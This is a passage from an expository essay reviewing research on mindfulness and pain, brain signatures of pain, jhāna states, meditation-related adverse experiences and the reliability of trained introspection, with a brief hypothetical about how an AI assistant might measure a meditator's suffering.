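| Sham meditation (20) | Sat with eyes closed and took a deep breath every few minutes | −8% | −27% |
| Placebo cream (19) | Had the fake lidocaine applied | −11% | −13% |
| Audiobook (19) | Listened to a book of natural history | +14% | +18% |

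Mindfulness reduced both ratings more than every alternative did, so expectation alone does not explain the relief. The brain scans also support this conclusion. Relief from mindfulness was associated with more activity in regions that help regulate pain, including the orbitofrontal cortex behind the forehead, while relief from the cream was associated with less activity in an area that processes touch and pain. In the sham group, relief was associated with slower breathing but not clearly with any change in brain activity.

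The table gives less support to the idea that mindfulness specifically separates pain from suffering. The meditators' intensity ratings fell by more than a quarter, so the pain itself seemed weaker to them. The sham group fit the contemplative description better, because their pain stayed almost as strong but bothered them a good deal less, even though they had not been taught to observe sensations without judgment. If sitting quietly and breathing deeply can have this effect, a gap between the two ratings is not evidence of any particular insight.

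*Brain mechanisms supporting the modulation of pain by mindfulness meditation*, an earlier paper from Zeidan's group, reported larger effects. After four days of training, meditating cut unpleasantness by 57% and intensity by 40% compared with resting. But that comparison doesn't control for the effect of believing that one is meditating.

### Practitioners with thousands of hours

Buddhists don't expect four days of practice to remove the second dart, so people who have practised for decades should show the separation between pain and its unpleasantness most clearly.

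The neuroscientist Joshua Grant compared 13 practitioners of Zen, a Japanese form of Buddhism, with 13 people who did not meditate, according to *Altered Neural Activity Associated with Mindfulness during Nociception*, a review of brain-imaging studies. The meditators were less sensitive to pain. During painful heat, they had more activity than the non-meditators in regions that process pain, such as the insula and the thalamus, and less in regions that evaluate and plan. The weaker the connection between the two sets of regions, the less sensitive a meditator was to pain. Grant took these results as a sign that the meditators' brains registered the heat fully but processed it less afterwards.

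That interpretation fits the two darts well, but there are others. *Meditation reduces pain-related neural activity* summarises another of Grant's studies, in which 19 Zen meditators had thicker cortex than 20 other people in several regions involved in pain. Across both groups, people with thicker cortex in some of these regions were less sensitive to pain. Years of practice might thicken the cortex, or people who feel less pain may be more likely to continue Zen training, which involves sitting still for hours on sore knees.

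Studies of Tibetan Buddhist practitioners separated pain's intensity from its unpleasantness more clearly. In *Altered anterior insula activation during anticipation and experience of painful stimuli* (2013), Antoine Lutz's team applied painful heat to novices and to experts with over 10,000 hours of practice while scanning their brains. The experts rated the heat as just as intense as the novices did, but less unpleasant. They had less brain activity than the novices before the heat, which suggests that they were not bracing for it. During the heat, they had more activity in the salience network, a group of regions that respond to whatever demands attention. They also got used to the pain faster.

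The differences might be largest when people have time to dread the pain. *Mindfulness meditation is related to sensory‐affective uncoupling of pain* (2020), by Zorn and colleagues, was designed around this idea. Volunteers knew that heat was coming but not whether it would last 8 or 16 seconds. The experts were 27 Tibetan Buddhist practitioners who had meditated for an average of 41,357 hours, or about 14 years of eight-hour days, according to the review *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators*. The novices had taken a weekend course and practised for about 20 hours.

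In both groups, meditating lowered the pain's unpleasantness but not its intensity, compared with deliberately thinking about something else. The longer heat made the pain more unpleasant for novices than for experts. The experts still had a gap between their intensity and unpleasantness ratings when they were not supposed to be meditating, so the skill seems to have become a habit.

Zorn's team also measured catastrophizing, the tendency to dwell on pain and expect the worst. The more people catastrophized, the less they separated intensity from unpleasantness during the long heat. *Mind-body practices, interoception and pain* summarises a later analysis in which the best predictor of low unpleasantness was the ability to step back from thoughts and see them as only thoughts. Neither this ability nor catastrophizing predicted intensity. These findings are probably the best laboratory evidence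 for the second dart, because they connect the unpleasantness of pain to the kind of thinking that the Buddha blamed for it.

None of these studies could randomly assign people to 10,000 hours of practice, so the experts may have differed from the controls before they took up meditation. The experts have also spent years hearing that pain need not be a burden, and they know how a good practitioner is expected to rate it. The studies also tested brief, harmless pain that volunteers could stop by moving a leg. Chronic pain has been harder to relieve. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Hilton and colleagues found that mindfulness had a small effect, but the studies varied too much for firm conclusions.

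### Different styles of meditation

Meditators do nearly opposite things with pain, depending on the practice. In focused attention, the meditator concentrates on one object, such as the breath, and returns to it after every distraction. In open monitoring, the meditator watches whatever arises, including the pain, without reacting. In loving-kindness practice, the meditator instead cultivates a feeling of warmth towards themselves and others.

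Concentrating on the breath might reduce how much of the pain signal gets through, and so lower ratings of both its intensity and its unpleasantness. Open monitoring lets the signal in but changes the response to it, which should lower only the unpleasantness. *Differential effects on pain intensity and unpleasantness of two meditation practices* (2010) supports the prediction about open monitoring. During that practice, long-term meditators reported less unpleasantness from painful heat than novices did, but equal intensity. When both groups focused on a cross away from the heat, neither rating differed significantly between them.

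*Dynamic processes of mindfulness-based alterations in pain perception* proposes that the way meditation reduces pain also changes with experience, with beginners using effort and advanced practitioners interfering with the pain less. That would explain why Zeidan's beginners reported weaker pain while the Tibetan experts did not. It fits Zorn's novices less well, since their intensity ratings did not fall either.

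*The Two Arrows of Pain* (Nicolardi, Simione and colleagues, 2022) tested the two darts more directly, by asking people about aversion itself. The researchers gave brief electric shocks to 12 monks and nuns from the Thai Forest tradition and 12 people with much less meditation experience. After each shock, participants rated their pain, their aversion to it and their "identification" with it, meaning how far they felt personally involved. They did this at rest and during each of the three styles.

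The less experienced group's results were roughly what a Buddhist teacher would hope for, but the monastics' were not. The less experienced group reported less aversion in all three styles of meditation, and less pain in focused attention and open monitoring. The monastics reported less pain only during loving-kindness, and their aversion did not fall in any style. Among them, more hours of practice predicted higher pain ratings.

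The doctrine could still accommodate this result. Monastics who have made equanimity a habit would also bring it to the resting condition, as Zorn's experts seemed to do, leaving little aversion for meditation to remove. The shocks also lasted only a twentieth of a second, which leaves much less time for aversion to develop than 16 seconds of heat. But if the doctrine predicts lower aversion during meditation and can also explain unchanged aversion, neither result gives it much support.

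Nicolardi and colleagues also looked at how ratings changed from one shock to the next. Aversion ratings helped predict later pain ratings, and vice versa. This is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment that changes aversion directly, because it only shows which ratings come before others. But if aversion does feed back into pain, the two darts are less separate than the image suggests, and someone who stopped minding a pain might then feel less of it.

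*Differential Effects of Meditation States on Neural Pain Processing* (Kolev, Malinowski and colleagues, 2026) reports different results from a larger set of participants in the same project, 19 monastics and 15 novices. The novices' pain and aversion fell only during loving-kindness, and the monastics' ratings did not change significantly in any style. The two papers share much of their data but differ on which practices relieve a beginner's pain, so the effects must be small enough to depend on who is in the sample and how researchers analyse the ratings.

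The newer paper adds recordings of the brain's electrical activity. No style of meditation changed the earliest responses in the sensory areas. In novices, loving-kindness meditation weakened a later wave that reflects how much attention a person gives to evaluating an event. In monastics, some of the changes came before the shock, as if they had prepared for it differently. Kolev and colleagues conclude that meditation doesn't change the incoming signal but does change what the brain does before and after it arrives. This conclusion is close to the Buddhist account, though the changes before the shock had no visible effect on the monastics' ratings.

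### Brain signatures of pain

A brain scan contains measurements from many thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels. A signature is a recipe for turning them into one number. Researchers scan people who are rating different amounts of pain, and a machine-learning program gives each voxel a weight, positive if more activity there predicts more pain and negative if it predicts less. To use the signature on a new person, they multiply the activity *a* in each voxel by its weight *w* and add up the results:

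response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

If a pattern had only three voxels, with weights of 2, 1 and −1, activity levels of 3, 2 and 1 would give a response of 6 + 2 − 1 = 7. Levels of 2, 4 and 1 would also give 7. The response measures how strongly the pattern is present overall, so two quite different brain states can produce the same number.

What a signature measures depends on what the program learned to predict. The Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) tracks the pain that rises and falls with the heat, and placebos barely affect it. In *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception*, Woo, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) used data from 137 people to build a second signature, SIIPS1, for changes in pain that the heat doesn't explain. If a person rates the same heat 5 on one occasion and 7 on the next, SIIPS1 is supposed to account for the extra 2. It responds to things like expectation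 and a sense of control.

These tools let researchers test where meditation acts. In *Neural Signatures of Pain Modulation in Short-Term and Long-Term Mindfulness Training*, Wielgosz and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned people to a standard eight-week mindfulness course, a health course of the same length without mindfulness, or a waiting list. They analysed results from 91 people who completed the pain test before and after this period. They also tested 30 long-term meditators, who all had at least three years of practice and had attended several intensive retreats.

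After the mindfulness course, the NPS response fell by 0.43 standard deviations compared with the health course, a modest effect that only just reached statistical significance. The two groups' own ratings did not differ, and people who had taken the health course reported at least as much relief, so the effect specific to mindfulness appeared only in the scans. *Can You Feel the Burn?*, an editorial on the trial, notes that the researchers had not predicted the direction of the change when they registered the study, and recommends a follow-up study that predicts it in advance.

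The long-term meditators showed the opposite mismatch. They rated the pain about one standard deviation less unpleasant than other people did, and about half a standard deviation less intense, yet neither signature differed between the groups. Among the meditators, those who had spent more hours on retreat had lower SIIPS1 responses, but hours of daily practice showed no such association. The researchers suggest that people drawn to meditation may start with stronger responses, which practice then reduces. Testing this would require a study that follows people for years.

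*Mindfulness Meditation and Placebo Modulate Different Brain Patterns To Reduce Pain*, from the US government health research centre NCCIH, describes a 2024 study in which Gabriel Riegner and colleagues used brain signatures to distinguish mindfulness from placebo. The study pooled two trials with 115 healthy participants. Four sessions of mindfulness lowered the NPS and a third signature, which tracks the negative emotion that comes with pain. The placebo cream lowered only SIIPS1, which mindfulness did not change. Sham meditation raised SIIPS1, even though it relieved pain about as well as the cream.

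This is good evidence that mindfulness is more than a placebo. It is not fully independent of the 2015 trial, because the sham and placebo groups are the same size as those in that trial and probably consist of the same people. In other work, Riegner found that relief was greater in people whose thalamus, which relays signals from the body, communicated less with the patch of cortex that represents the heated calf. Both results suggest that beginners dampen the sensation as well as their reaction to it. They are hard to reconcile with the electrical recordings, in which no style of meditation changed early sensory processing, though heat lasting minutes may not be comparable to a momentary shock.

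### Deep absorption and cessation

Heat experiments test whether people can mind pain less. Some contemplatives make the stronger claim that training can lead to states without any suffering. The best-described examples are the *jhānas*, a series of eight states of deep concentration. Practitioners describe the early ones as full of joy and the later ones as spacious, with little sense of a body or a self.

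Until recently, almost everything scientists knew about the jhānas' effect on the brain came from studies of single meditators. *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* reports on one practitioner whose visual and language areas became less active during jhāna, which matched the report that the outside world dims and inner speech fades. Treves, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation*, scanned another meditator 27 times. Repeated scans can show that one person enters a state reliably, but not whether the same changes occur in other people's brains.

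*The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness* (Yang, Potash and colleagues, 2025) reports the first group study of jhāna with a very powerful scanner, in 20 people. Compared with counting and memory tasks, jhāna reduced local activity towards the front of the brain and increased it in sensory areas at the back. The study confirmed some of the team's earlier findings from a single meditator, but the overall energy of brain activity mostly decreased during jhāna in the group, whereas it had increased in that meditator.

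The researchers also report that jhāna goes with "reduced suffering-related processes". They inferred this from brain scans, without measuring suffering. They compared the scans with maps that link patterns of brain activity to topics, built from thousands of published experiments. Activity during jhāna looked less like the maps for fear, stress, loss and anxiety, and more like those for attention.

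It also looked less like the maps for emotion, mood and valence in general, and less like those for memory and eating. The weaker match with emotion is strange for a series of states that begins with bliss, and it suggests that the comparison may be detecting a lack of ordinary emotional thinking, pleasant or unpleasant. The practitioners' own reports of joy and equanimity are better evidence that they were not suffering.

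Some advanced meditators also report cessations, brief periods in which consciousness stops. *Within‐subject reliability of brain networks during advanced meditation*, another single-person study, mentions voluntary cessations that leave lasting insight and clarity. Ruben Laukkonen, whose proposal for contemplative AI includes "boundless care", is one of the few scientists who have studied them. If nothing is experienced during a cessation, there is no suffering in it, but the same is true of general anaesthesia. Practitioners value how they feel afterwards, which a measure taken during the cessation would not capture.

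### Whether a scan could measure suffering

A designer who distrusts ratings might hope to replace them with a brain scan. The signatures work on people whose scans were not used to develop them. In the trial by Wielgosz and colleagues, each of the two signatures distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A conference poster by Riegner, Dean and colleagues, *Mindfulness-Meditation effects on fMRI Pain Signatures of Nociception, Negative Affect, and Placebo*, reports 84% for the NPS and 92% for SIIPS1.

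It is much easier to tell a burn from a warm touch than to tell how bad the burn is. Across participants in the mindfulness trial, the correlation between SIIPS1 and rated intensity was 0.19, so the signature accounted for less than 4% of the variance in ratings. The researchers had adjusted the heat so that everyone would find it about equally painful, which left less variance to explain. Even so, nobody could use a signature this weakly correlated with ratings to decide which of two patients needs help more.

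Age makes the comparison worse. Older participants had weaker responses on both signatures but did not report less pain, so a hospital that relied on the scan would undertreat them. The units are also arbitrary and depend on the scanner and the study, so a response of zero does not mean no pain, and one person's 5 may not equal another's. A true zero and units that are comparable between people are two of the things a value target most needs from a scale.

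Even with a precise scan, researchers have to infer experience from brain activity, which is called reverse inference. Pain activates the insula, but so do many other things, so insula activity alone doesn't show that someone is in pain. The jhāna study's comparison with published maps depends on this kind of inference. Signatures reduce the problem because researchers can test whether a whole pattern of activity also responds to things other than pain. They don't remove it, because nobody can test every brain state, and the training data leave out states like deep meditation.

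Intensity and unpleasantness are also hard to assign to separate brain regions. *Pain and the emotional brain* compared the two ratings from trial to trial and found that activity throughout the brain tracked unpleasantness more closely, with no region tracking intensity better. A signature trained on intensity may therefore already reflect a good deal of unpleasantness.

The hardest case for brain measures of suffering is pain that a person feels but does not mind. The NPS tracks the injury, so it would probably overstate the suffering of the adept with a kidney stone and of a person with pain asymbolia. Salience network activity would be no better a guide, since Lutz's experts had more of it than novices but found the pain less unpleasant. A measure of the reaction to pain should do better, and SIIPS1 is the closest to one, but it did not distinguish long-term meditators from other people,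 even though their unpleasantness ratings differed widely.

The scan cannot establish that it was right and the meditators' ratings were wrong, because researchers trained SIIPS1 to recognise pain using other people's ratings. To train a program to recognise pain that doesn't bother the person feeling it, researchers would need examples from people who have such pain, and would have to rely on those people's reports of what they felt.

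## Distress during meditation and how it is judged

The long-term meditators in the pain experiments were people who had kept meditating. Other meditators have had panic attacks, returning memories of abuse, or the feeling that they no longer existed, and some needed hospital treatment. Contemplative teachers don't regard all of this distress as something to remove, and they say some of it is a sign that the practice is working.

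An adverse experience is distress that occurs during a period of practice, whatever its cause, while an adverse effect is distress that the practice caused. A student who takes up meditation just before her exams and feels anxious has had an adverse experience, but her exams may have caused the anxiety. Many surveys report "adverse effects" when they have established only that people felt bad and blamed meditation.

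### Interviews with people who had difficulties

For *The varieties of contemplative experience* (2017), Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues interviewed 60 Western Buddhist meditators, 20 each from the Theravāda, Zen and Tibetan traditions. They also interviewed 32 teachers and clinicians, some of whom were among the 60. The researchers sought out meditators with difficult experiences and excluded four who had none to report, so the study describes the difficulties but can't show how common they are.

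They sorted the experiences into 59 categories covering thinking, perception, emotion, the body, motivation, the sense of self and social life. The most common category was fear, anxiety, panic or paranoia, which 82% reported, but 75% also reported positive emotions such as bliss. Traumatic memories came back to 43%, and 25% lost the basic sense of existing as a self. Few of the categories were bad for everyone. When the boundary between self and world dissolved, for example, some people were curious, some blissful and some terrified.

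The difficulties were often serious. Of the meditators, 73% had moderate or severe impairment, which meant losing at least a quarter of their usual functioning or needing treatment. Suicidality affected 17%, and 17% needed inpatient care. Symptoms typically lasted between one and three years. Most of the meditators had experience or guidance, since 60% were meditation teachers themselves and three-quarters were working with a teacher when the trouble began. It usually began during or just after a retreat, and for 18% it began within their first 50 hours of practice.

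To judge whether meditation was the cause, Lindahl and colleagues borrowed criteria that drug regulators apply to individual cases. About 60% of the meditators said their symptoms eased when they practised less, and about as many said the symptoms returned when they resumed. These reports are better evidence than simply blaming meditation. But people were often recalling events from years before, and they probably cut back when they felt worst, at a point when many would have improved anyway.

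### Why the surveys disagree

Published estimates of how many meditators have side effects range from 1% to about two-thirds. In *Incidence and Predictors of Meditation-Related Unusual Experiences and Adverse Effects*, Van Dam, Targett and colleagues (2025) show how much of this spread can come from the way people are asked. They surveyed 886 American meditators, chosen to resemble the country's meditators as a whole, and asked each of them about side effects in several ways.

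| What the meditators reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Any unusual experience | 96.6% |
| At least one item on the Meditation-Related Adverse Effects Scale, a checklist | 78.3% |
| An adverse effect, on a longer checklist that also asks how intense and how pleasant each experience was | 58.4% |
| A challenging, difficult or distressing experience | 31.4% |
| Trouble functioning because of adverse effects | 9.1% |

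Van Dam explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Does Meditation Come With Side Effects?* that when researchers ask an open question, people may not mention an experience because they don't know whether it counts. A checklist reminds them, but it can also pick up experiences they didn't mind. Greater sensitivity to sound is on one such list, and people who report it often like it.

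Survey results agree more closely when the surveys ask a single, similar question. Schlosser, Sparby and colleagues (2019), in *Unpleasant meditation-related experiences in regular meditators*, asked 1,232 people whether they had ever had "particularly unpleasant experiences" that they thought meditation might have caused, and 25.6% said yes. Pauly, Bergmann and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation*, asked 1,370 people nearly the same question, and 22% said yes.

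Pauly's team also asked how severe the experiences were. Of all participants, 8.9% described a mild experience without consequences and 8.8% a moderate, distressing one. Another 3.1% had a severe experience that called for countermeasures, 0.9% had one with lasting consequences, and 0.2% had one that was life-threatening or put them in hospital. The team counted moderate and worse experiences as adverse, a total of 13%. Baer, Crane and colleagues (2019), in *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs*, discuss the same scale but do not think moderate events amount to harm. By their standard, the figure would be about 4%. For comparison, they report that 3% to 10% of psychotherapy clients get worse during treatment.

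In both single-question surveys, people who had been on a retreat were more likely to report unpleasant experiences, and in Pauly's their odds were nearly twice as high. Retreats may cause these experiences, or the people who go on them may already differ from other meditators. Religious participants in Schlosser's survey were less likely to report unpleasant experiences. A religious explanation might make the same experience less unpleasant, though a one-off survey can't establish that. Both surveys also recruited people who were still meditating, so they missed anyone who had quit because of a bad experience.

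### Two trials of a meditation app

A better way to find out what meditation causes is to compare people who do it with people who don't. Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training*, using two trials of the Healthy Minds Program, an app that combines guided meditations with short lessons on well-being. All participants had elevated anxiety or depression and little or no meditation experience.

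| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who answered | 315 US students | 396 US adults |
| Length | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Average time spent meditating | 3.8 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Reported an adverse experience | 27.9% | 10.1% |
| Reported impaired functioning | 6.7% | 3% |
| Ticked at least one item on a checklist | 65.4% | 41.9% |
| Had an adverse experience but were glad to have taken part | 89.8% of 88 people | 90% of 40 people |

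Wording probably explains part of the gap between the two trials. The first questionnaire covered "challenging, difficult, or distressing" experiences, and the second only distressing ones, because learning an instrument is also challenging. The adults also started out less anxious than the students. In both trials, most of the impairment lasted a day or less. Lonelier people reported more adverse experiences.

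Depression got noticeably worse in about 11% of participants across the two trials, and anxiety in about as many. Each improved in more than half of participants. Students whose anxiety improved reported slightly more frequent adverse experiences than the other students, so feeling bad during the training was not a sign that it was failing.

Payment in the second trial did not depend on how much people used the app, and 47 participants barely meditated. Of these, 31 did only a five-minute introductory meditation, and 16 listened to the lessons without doing any guided meditation. The 47 did not differ significantly from the other participants in how often they had adverse experiences, how many checklist items they ticked, or how often their depression or anxiety got worse. Beloborodova and colleagues conclude that meditation did not cause the experiences, so they should not count as adverse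 effects.

That conclusion is too strong for 47 people. If about 10% of them had adverse experiences, like the sample as a whole, that would be five people. If meditation doubled the risk, there would be two or three, and chance could easily hide that difference. The comparison also wasn't randomised, because people chose to skip the meditations, and some may have stopped after the introductory one because they disliked it. The main question in the second trial also asked about distress from using *the app*, so someone upset by a lesson could truthfully say yes without having meditated.

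The trials give good reason to doubt people's own explanations of their distress. Three earlier randomised trials of digital meditation programmes, summarised by Beloborodova and colleagues, provide stronger evidence that such programmes are fairly safe. In all three, people assigned to the programme were less likely to get worse than people on a waiting list. We can infer little about retreats from any of these trials. Among the meditators Lindahl's team interviewed, 41% were practising at least ten hours a day when their difficulties began. In one day they did more than twice as much as the average student in the app trial did in two weeks.

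### The case that researchers miss most of the harm

Other researchers think that the usual methods miss most of the harm. Schlosser and colleagues describe a review in which only 1% of some 4,000 people in trials of mindfulness courses reported an adverse event. But the reviewers found that only 36 of 231 eligible trials included any statement about adverse events. Patients also seldom volunteer bad news to the people treating them, and Lindahl and colleagues cite an estimate that relying on them to do so understates the true rate of adverse events by a factor of more than 20.

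Beloborodova's team did ask directly, so this objection does not apply to their trials. The amount of practice is a bigger problem for generalising from them. Willoughby Britton, who also worked on the interview study, found that people in an eight-week course, who practised for over 32 hours on average, had more adverse experiences the more they practised. In the first app trial, the amount of practice made no difference, but nobody had practised very much.

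The two positions are compatible if light use of an app rarely hurts anyone and intensive practice sometimes does. The waiting-list results are also compatible with some harm, because a programme can make a few people worse while preventing a larger number from getting worse. The risk of ordinary daily practice over months or years remains unclear. Ofori Ward, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation*, plan to follow 600 beginners for a year and ask about difficulties every month, with results due in January 2028. Asking monthly should avoid much of the problem with memory, but the study won't assign participants to meditate or not, so it will still be hard to say what caused their distress.

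### Stages of fear and Zen sickness

Buddhists knew that meditation could be distressing long before psychologists began counting cases. Theravāda teachers describe a series of "insight knowledges". In an early one, the meditator sees experiences arise and pass away very quickly, often with excitement or joy. Then everything seems to dissolve. The "knowledge of appearance as terror" follows, then stages of misery and disgust, before the mind settles into equanimity. The traditional name for the difficult stages is *dukkha-ñāṇa*, the knowledges of suffering, and many Western meditators call them the "dark night", after John of the Cross.

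On this account, the meditator is terrified because they have seen that nothing they perceive is solid or lasting, which is not what causes an ordinary panic attack. Someone who calmed them down and sent them home would be interrupting the process partway through.

Zen teachers use the word *makyō* for visions and other distortions that a meditator should let go. But they also recognise "Zen sickness", an illness brought on by practice, which the eighteenth-century master Hakuin described. *Progress or Pathology?* (Lindahl, Cooper and colleagues, 2020), a further analysis of the same interviews, describes a Zen practitioner who had a very hot head, cold legs, constant tension in the solar plexus and frequent panic attacks. A mentor told him that this was probably Zen sickness, and he found acupuncture and medication helpful. Tibetan Buddhists have a similar idea, a disorder of the body's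 "wind", and one practitioner treated it by stopping meditation, changing his diet and taking Tibetan medicine.

The traditions regard only some distress as progress, and they disagree about which. When a Zen practitioner told her teacher about a hallucination, the teacher called it "very encouraging" but warned her not to chase it. A Theravāda teacher called any vision or hallucination a big red flag, apart from the lights that meditators expect during concentration. Schlosser and colleagues note that even within one tradition, some Buddhists treat unpleasant experiences as stages of the path, while others blame them on trying too hard.

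### Telling progress from pathology

Lindahl and colleagues found eleven criteria that teachers and practitioners used to decide what an experience was or whether someone needed help. The criteria were the nature of the experience, how distressing it was, how long it lasted, whether the person could control it, whether they could tell it from reality, and whether they could still function. The others were what had set it off, what it led to, how it fitted the local culture, the person's health history, and whether the teacher could deal with it.

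Teachers applied the criteria inconsistently. One monastic teacher said that no difficult stage of insight should last more than a day, while another thought that the stages together could last months or years. One teacher expected a meditator in the stage of terror to be able to stay seated in the room, and took running out as a sign that something else was wrong. Another accepted that the meditator loses control at some point in the practice.

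The community also affected the outcome. A Zen practitioner had to leave the monastery after he roared at a nun and then could not stop laughing. A monk told him, "This is not Zen," and he later decided that meditation had set off a manic episode. In a different community, a practitioner in a trance also yelled at someone. Two people took the practitioner out of the hall and stayed to help, and the retreat continued.

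Two of the criteria look especially weak. The first is outcome. One teacher distinguished the dark night from depression by saying that only the dark night leads to equanimity. That may be true, but it can't help someone decide whether to call a doctor while the distress is still going on. The second is psychiatric history. Some teachers said that only people with existing problems got into difficulty, yet just 32% of the meditators interviewed reported a psychiatric history. Lindahl and colleagues point out that the two criteria together let teachers credit the practice for good outcomes and blame the student for bad ones.

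Misjudging a meditator's distress can do harm. A Tibetan Buddhist practitioner began having flashbacks of childhood sexual abuse that she had suppressed. A fellow practitioner told her that the flashbacks were part of her purification, and she felt that her community wanted her to carry on with her practices and let the rest go. *I was trying to save the world*, a study of delusion-like ideas among Western Buddhist meditators, reports that eleven participants were prescribed antipsychotic drugs and five were hospitalized. Many kept meditating, and many explained what had happened in a mixture of Buddhist and medical terms. Some of their ideas were ordinary Buddhist beliefs, so it was debatable whether "delusion" was the right word.

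### A lost sense of self

One woman in the interviews had a distressing change in her sense of self and wondered whether it was enlightenment. She asked her teacher, who said that it was not, "because you were suffering too much". The woman found this a very powerful statement.

Others could have answered her differently. Buddhists hold that there is no lasting self to find, and some of those interviewed saw an enduring change in the sense of self as a goal of practice. A teacher with these views might have told her that she was seeing correctly and that her fear was an expected part of the stages of insight. A psychiatrist might see the same change as depersonalisation, a feeling of being detached from oneself. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, advises against diagnosing a disorder when people deliberately bring on this state through meditation, but adds that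 some people lose control of the state over time and come to fear it.

These answers depend on different facts. The woman's own teacher wanted to know how much she was suffering. The psychiatrist would ask whether she could make it stop. A teacher concerned with insight would ask what she had understood, and might wait to see what came next. She could be frightened, unable to make it stop and right about the self at the same time, and then all three would have grounds for their answers.

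Under her teacher's rule, too much suffering shows that an experience was not enlightenment, so enlightenment by definition can't involve much suffering. A designer testing whether awakening ends suffering could not rely on this teacher to identify who is awakened, because the teacher would already have excluded anyone who was suffering.

### What an AI system would record

Suppose an AI assistant designed to reduce this woman's suffering had been helping her with her practice. If it measured her suffering by asking her to rate her distress every evening, it would probably advise her to stop meditating. That advice could protect someone heading for a breakdown, but it would also lead people to leave retreats at the stage of terror, when many Theravāda teachers would tell them to stay.

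The designers could instead ask her a year later whether she was glad to have gone through it. People often are, but in the app trials the answer barely distinguished those who had an adverse experience from those who had none. About 90% of the first group were glad to have taken part, compared with 92% or 93% of the second. The answer also comes too late to guide what the assistant does at the time, and it misses people who dropped out or became too ill to reply. It might also depend on whether her community spent the year telling her that she had been purified or her doctor told her that she had been ill.

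The teacher can judge the distress sooner and draw on experience with other students. But the verdict depends on which teacher the meditator has, and teachers have reputations and retreat centres to protect.

Averaging the three would still require someone to decide how to weigh terror now against gladness next year. Lindahl and colleagues favour assessments that begin with the meditator's own values and goals. That seems right for most people, but they acknowledge it can fail in mania or psychosis, when someone may be unable to judge what is good for them.

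Teachers and practitioners in the interviews often set aside what an experience was and asked only whether the person needed help, a question on which they agreed much more. All of them treated suicidality as an emergency, and most teachers would step in when a student stopped sleeping and eating or lost touch with reality. An AI assistant could follow a similar rule without determining whether the woman was enlightened or ill. But the rule doesn't measure how bad her fear was, and a system that minimises suffering needs that measure for every evening of the retreat.

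## How reliable trained introspection is as measurement

A measure of the woman's fear would have to start from what she says about it, because brain signatures and teachers' judgments both depend on such reports. Contemplatives claim to give better reports than other people. The claim is plausible, since a wine taster picks out flavours that most drinkers miss. But a taster can check a guess against the label, and a comparable check for a feeling is much harder to find.

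### The case against ordinary introspection

Introspection means looking at one's own current experience. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people make large mistakes when they do this, even when they reflect calmly and carefully. Psychologists already knew that people misjudge why they feel or choose something, but Schwitzgebel claims they also misjudge the experience itself.

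His best example is vision. Most people tell him that they see a good part of their desk clearly at any moment. He suggests a test in which you look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side at arm's length. The card has to come almost to the centre before you can tell a jack from a queen, because sharp vision covers only an area about the size of a thumbnail at that distance. People overlook this because they move their eyes to whatever they are wondering about, so everything they check looks clear. After some practice at attending to the edges, most of the people he talks to decide that their first answer was wrong. If the first answer was in fact right, introspection has still misled them, because they reached the second by careful attention.

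Emotions are closer to suffering, and Schwitzgebel thinks people judge them no more accurately. When his wife says he seems angry about doing the dishes, he looks inward and finds no anger. He is usually wrong, because she reads his face better than he introspects. Experts also disagree about basic features of experience. Participants in a 2002 seminar for philosophers of mind spent a week on whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond mental images and emotions. At the end, 17 said yes and eight said no.

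Defenders of introspection prefer pain as an example. Schwitzgebel accepts that it is hard to be badly wrong about a vivid pain, but people confuse mild pains with itches, and a football player may sincerely deny that he is hurt. The adept with a kidney stone claims both that the pain is severe and that there is no aversion to it. Even on Schwitzgebel's view, the first claim is fairly safe. The second is less safe, because it is more like Schwitzgebel's own report that he isn't angry about the dishes.

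Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, reply that arguments against the reliability of introspection may conflate two kinds of it. Roughly, one is being aware of a pain, and the other is judging that the pain has some feature, such as being sharp. People might be unreliable at the second without being unreliable at the first. This distinction may preserve an important kind of self-knowledge, but it doesn't help with measurement, because rating a pain at 6 is a judgment of the second kind.

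Introspective reports are sometimes accurate when tested. *Training Visual Imagery* describes an experiment in which people imagined a pattern, rated how vivid the image was, and then looked at a display that showed each eye a different pattern. People usually see only one of the two patterns at a time. The more vivid they had rated the image, the more likely they were to see the pattern they had imagined. This result would be hard to fake, and it shows that people can track how one private experience varies from moment to moment.

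Schwitzgebel points out that Eastern meditative traditions share his low opinion of ordinary introspection but believe training can correct its faults. In 2008, he saw no robust scientific support for that belief. He thinks people are confident in their introspection because nobody ever shows them that they were wrong about their own experience.

### Tests of meditators' accuracy

To test whether trained introspection is accurate, researchers need an independent measure to compare reports with. *Meditation Experience Predicts Introspective Accuracy* (Fox, Zakarauskas and colleagues, 2012), the study most favourable to meditators, used the sense of touch. The researchers asked 38 people, with between one hour and 15,000 hours of meditation practice, to move their attention slowly through the body for about half an hour. Only clothes and cushions touched the parts they attended to. Afterwards,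 the participants rated how clear or intense the sensations were in each of 20 regions, such as the lips, the thumb and the back.

The researchers compared these ratings with published figures on how sensitive each region is and how much of the brain's touch area it takes up. The correlation averaged 0.44 for the nine most experienced meditators and −0.11, no better than guessing, for the nine least experienced. The novices as a group rated the back, abdomen and chest highest, although these are among the least sensitive parts of the body. The experts rated the lips, thumb and index finger highest.

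The published figures came from other people, so Fox and colleagues could not tell whether a meditator was right about their own thumb. The experts were also much older, averaging 50 against 29, and people with a talent for noticing sensations may be more likely to keep meditating. Teachers of this practice also tell students that the fingertips and face usually give clear sensations and that the back and legs are duller, so someone who had learned this could score well without observing anything.

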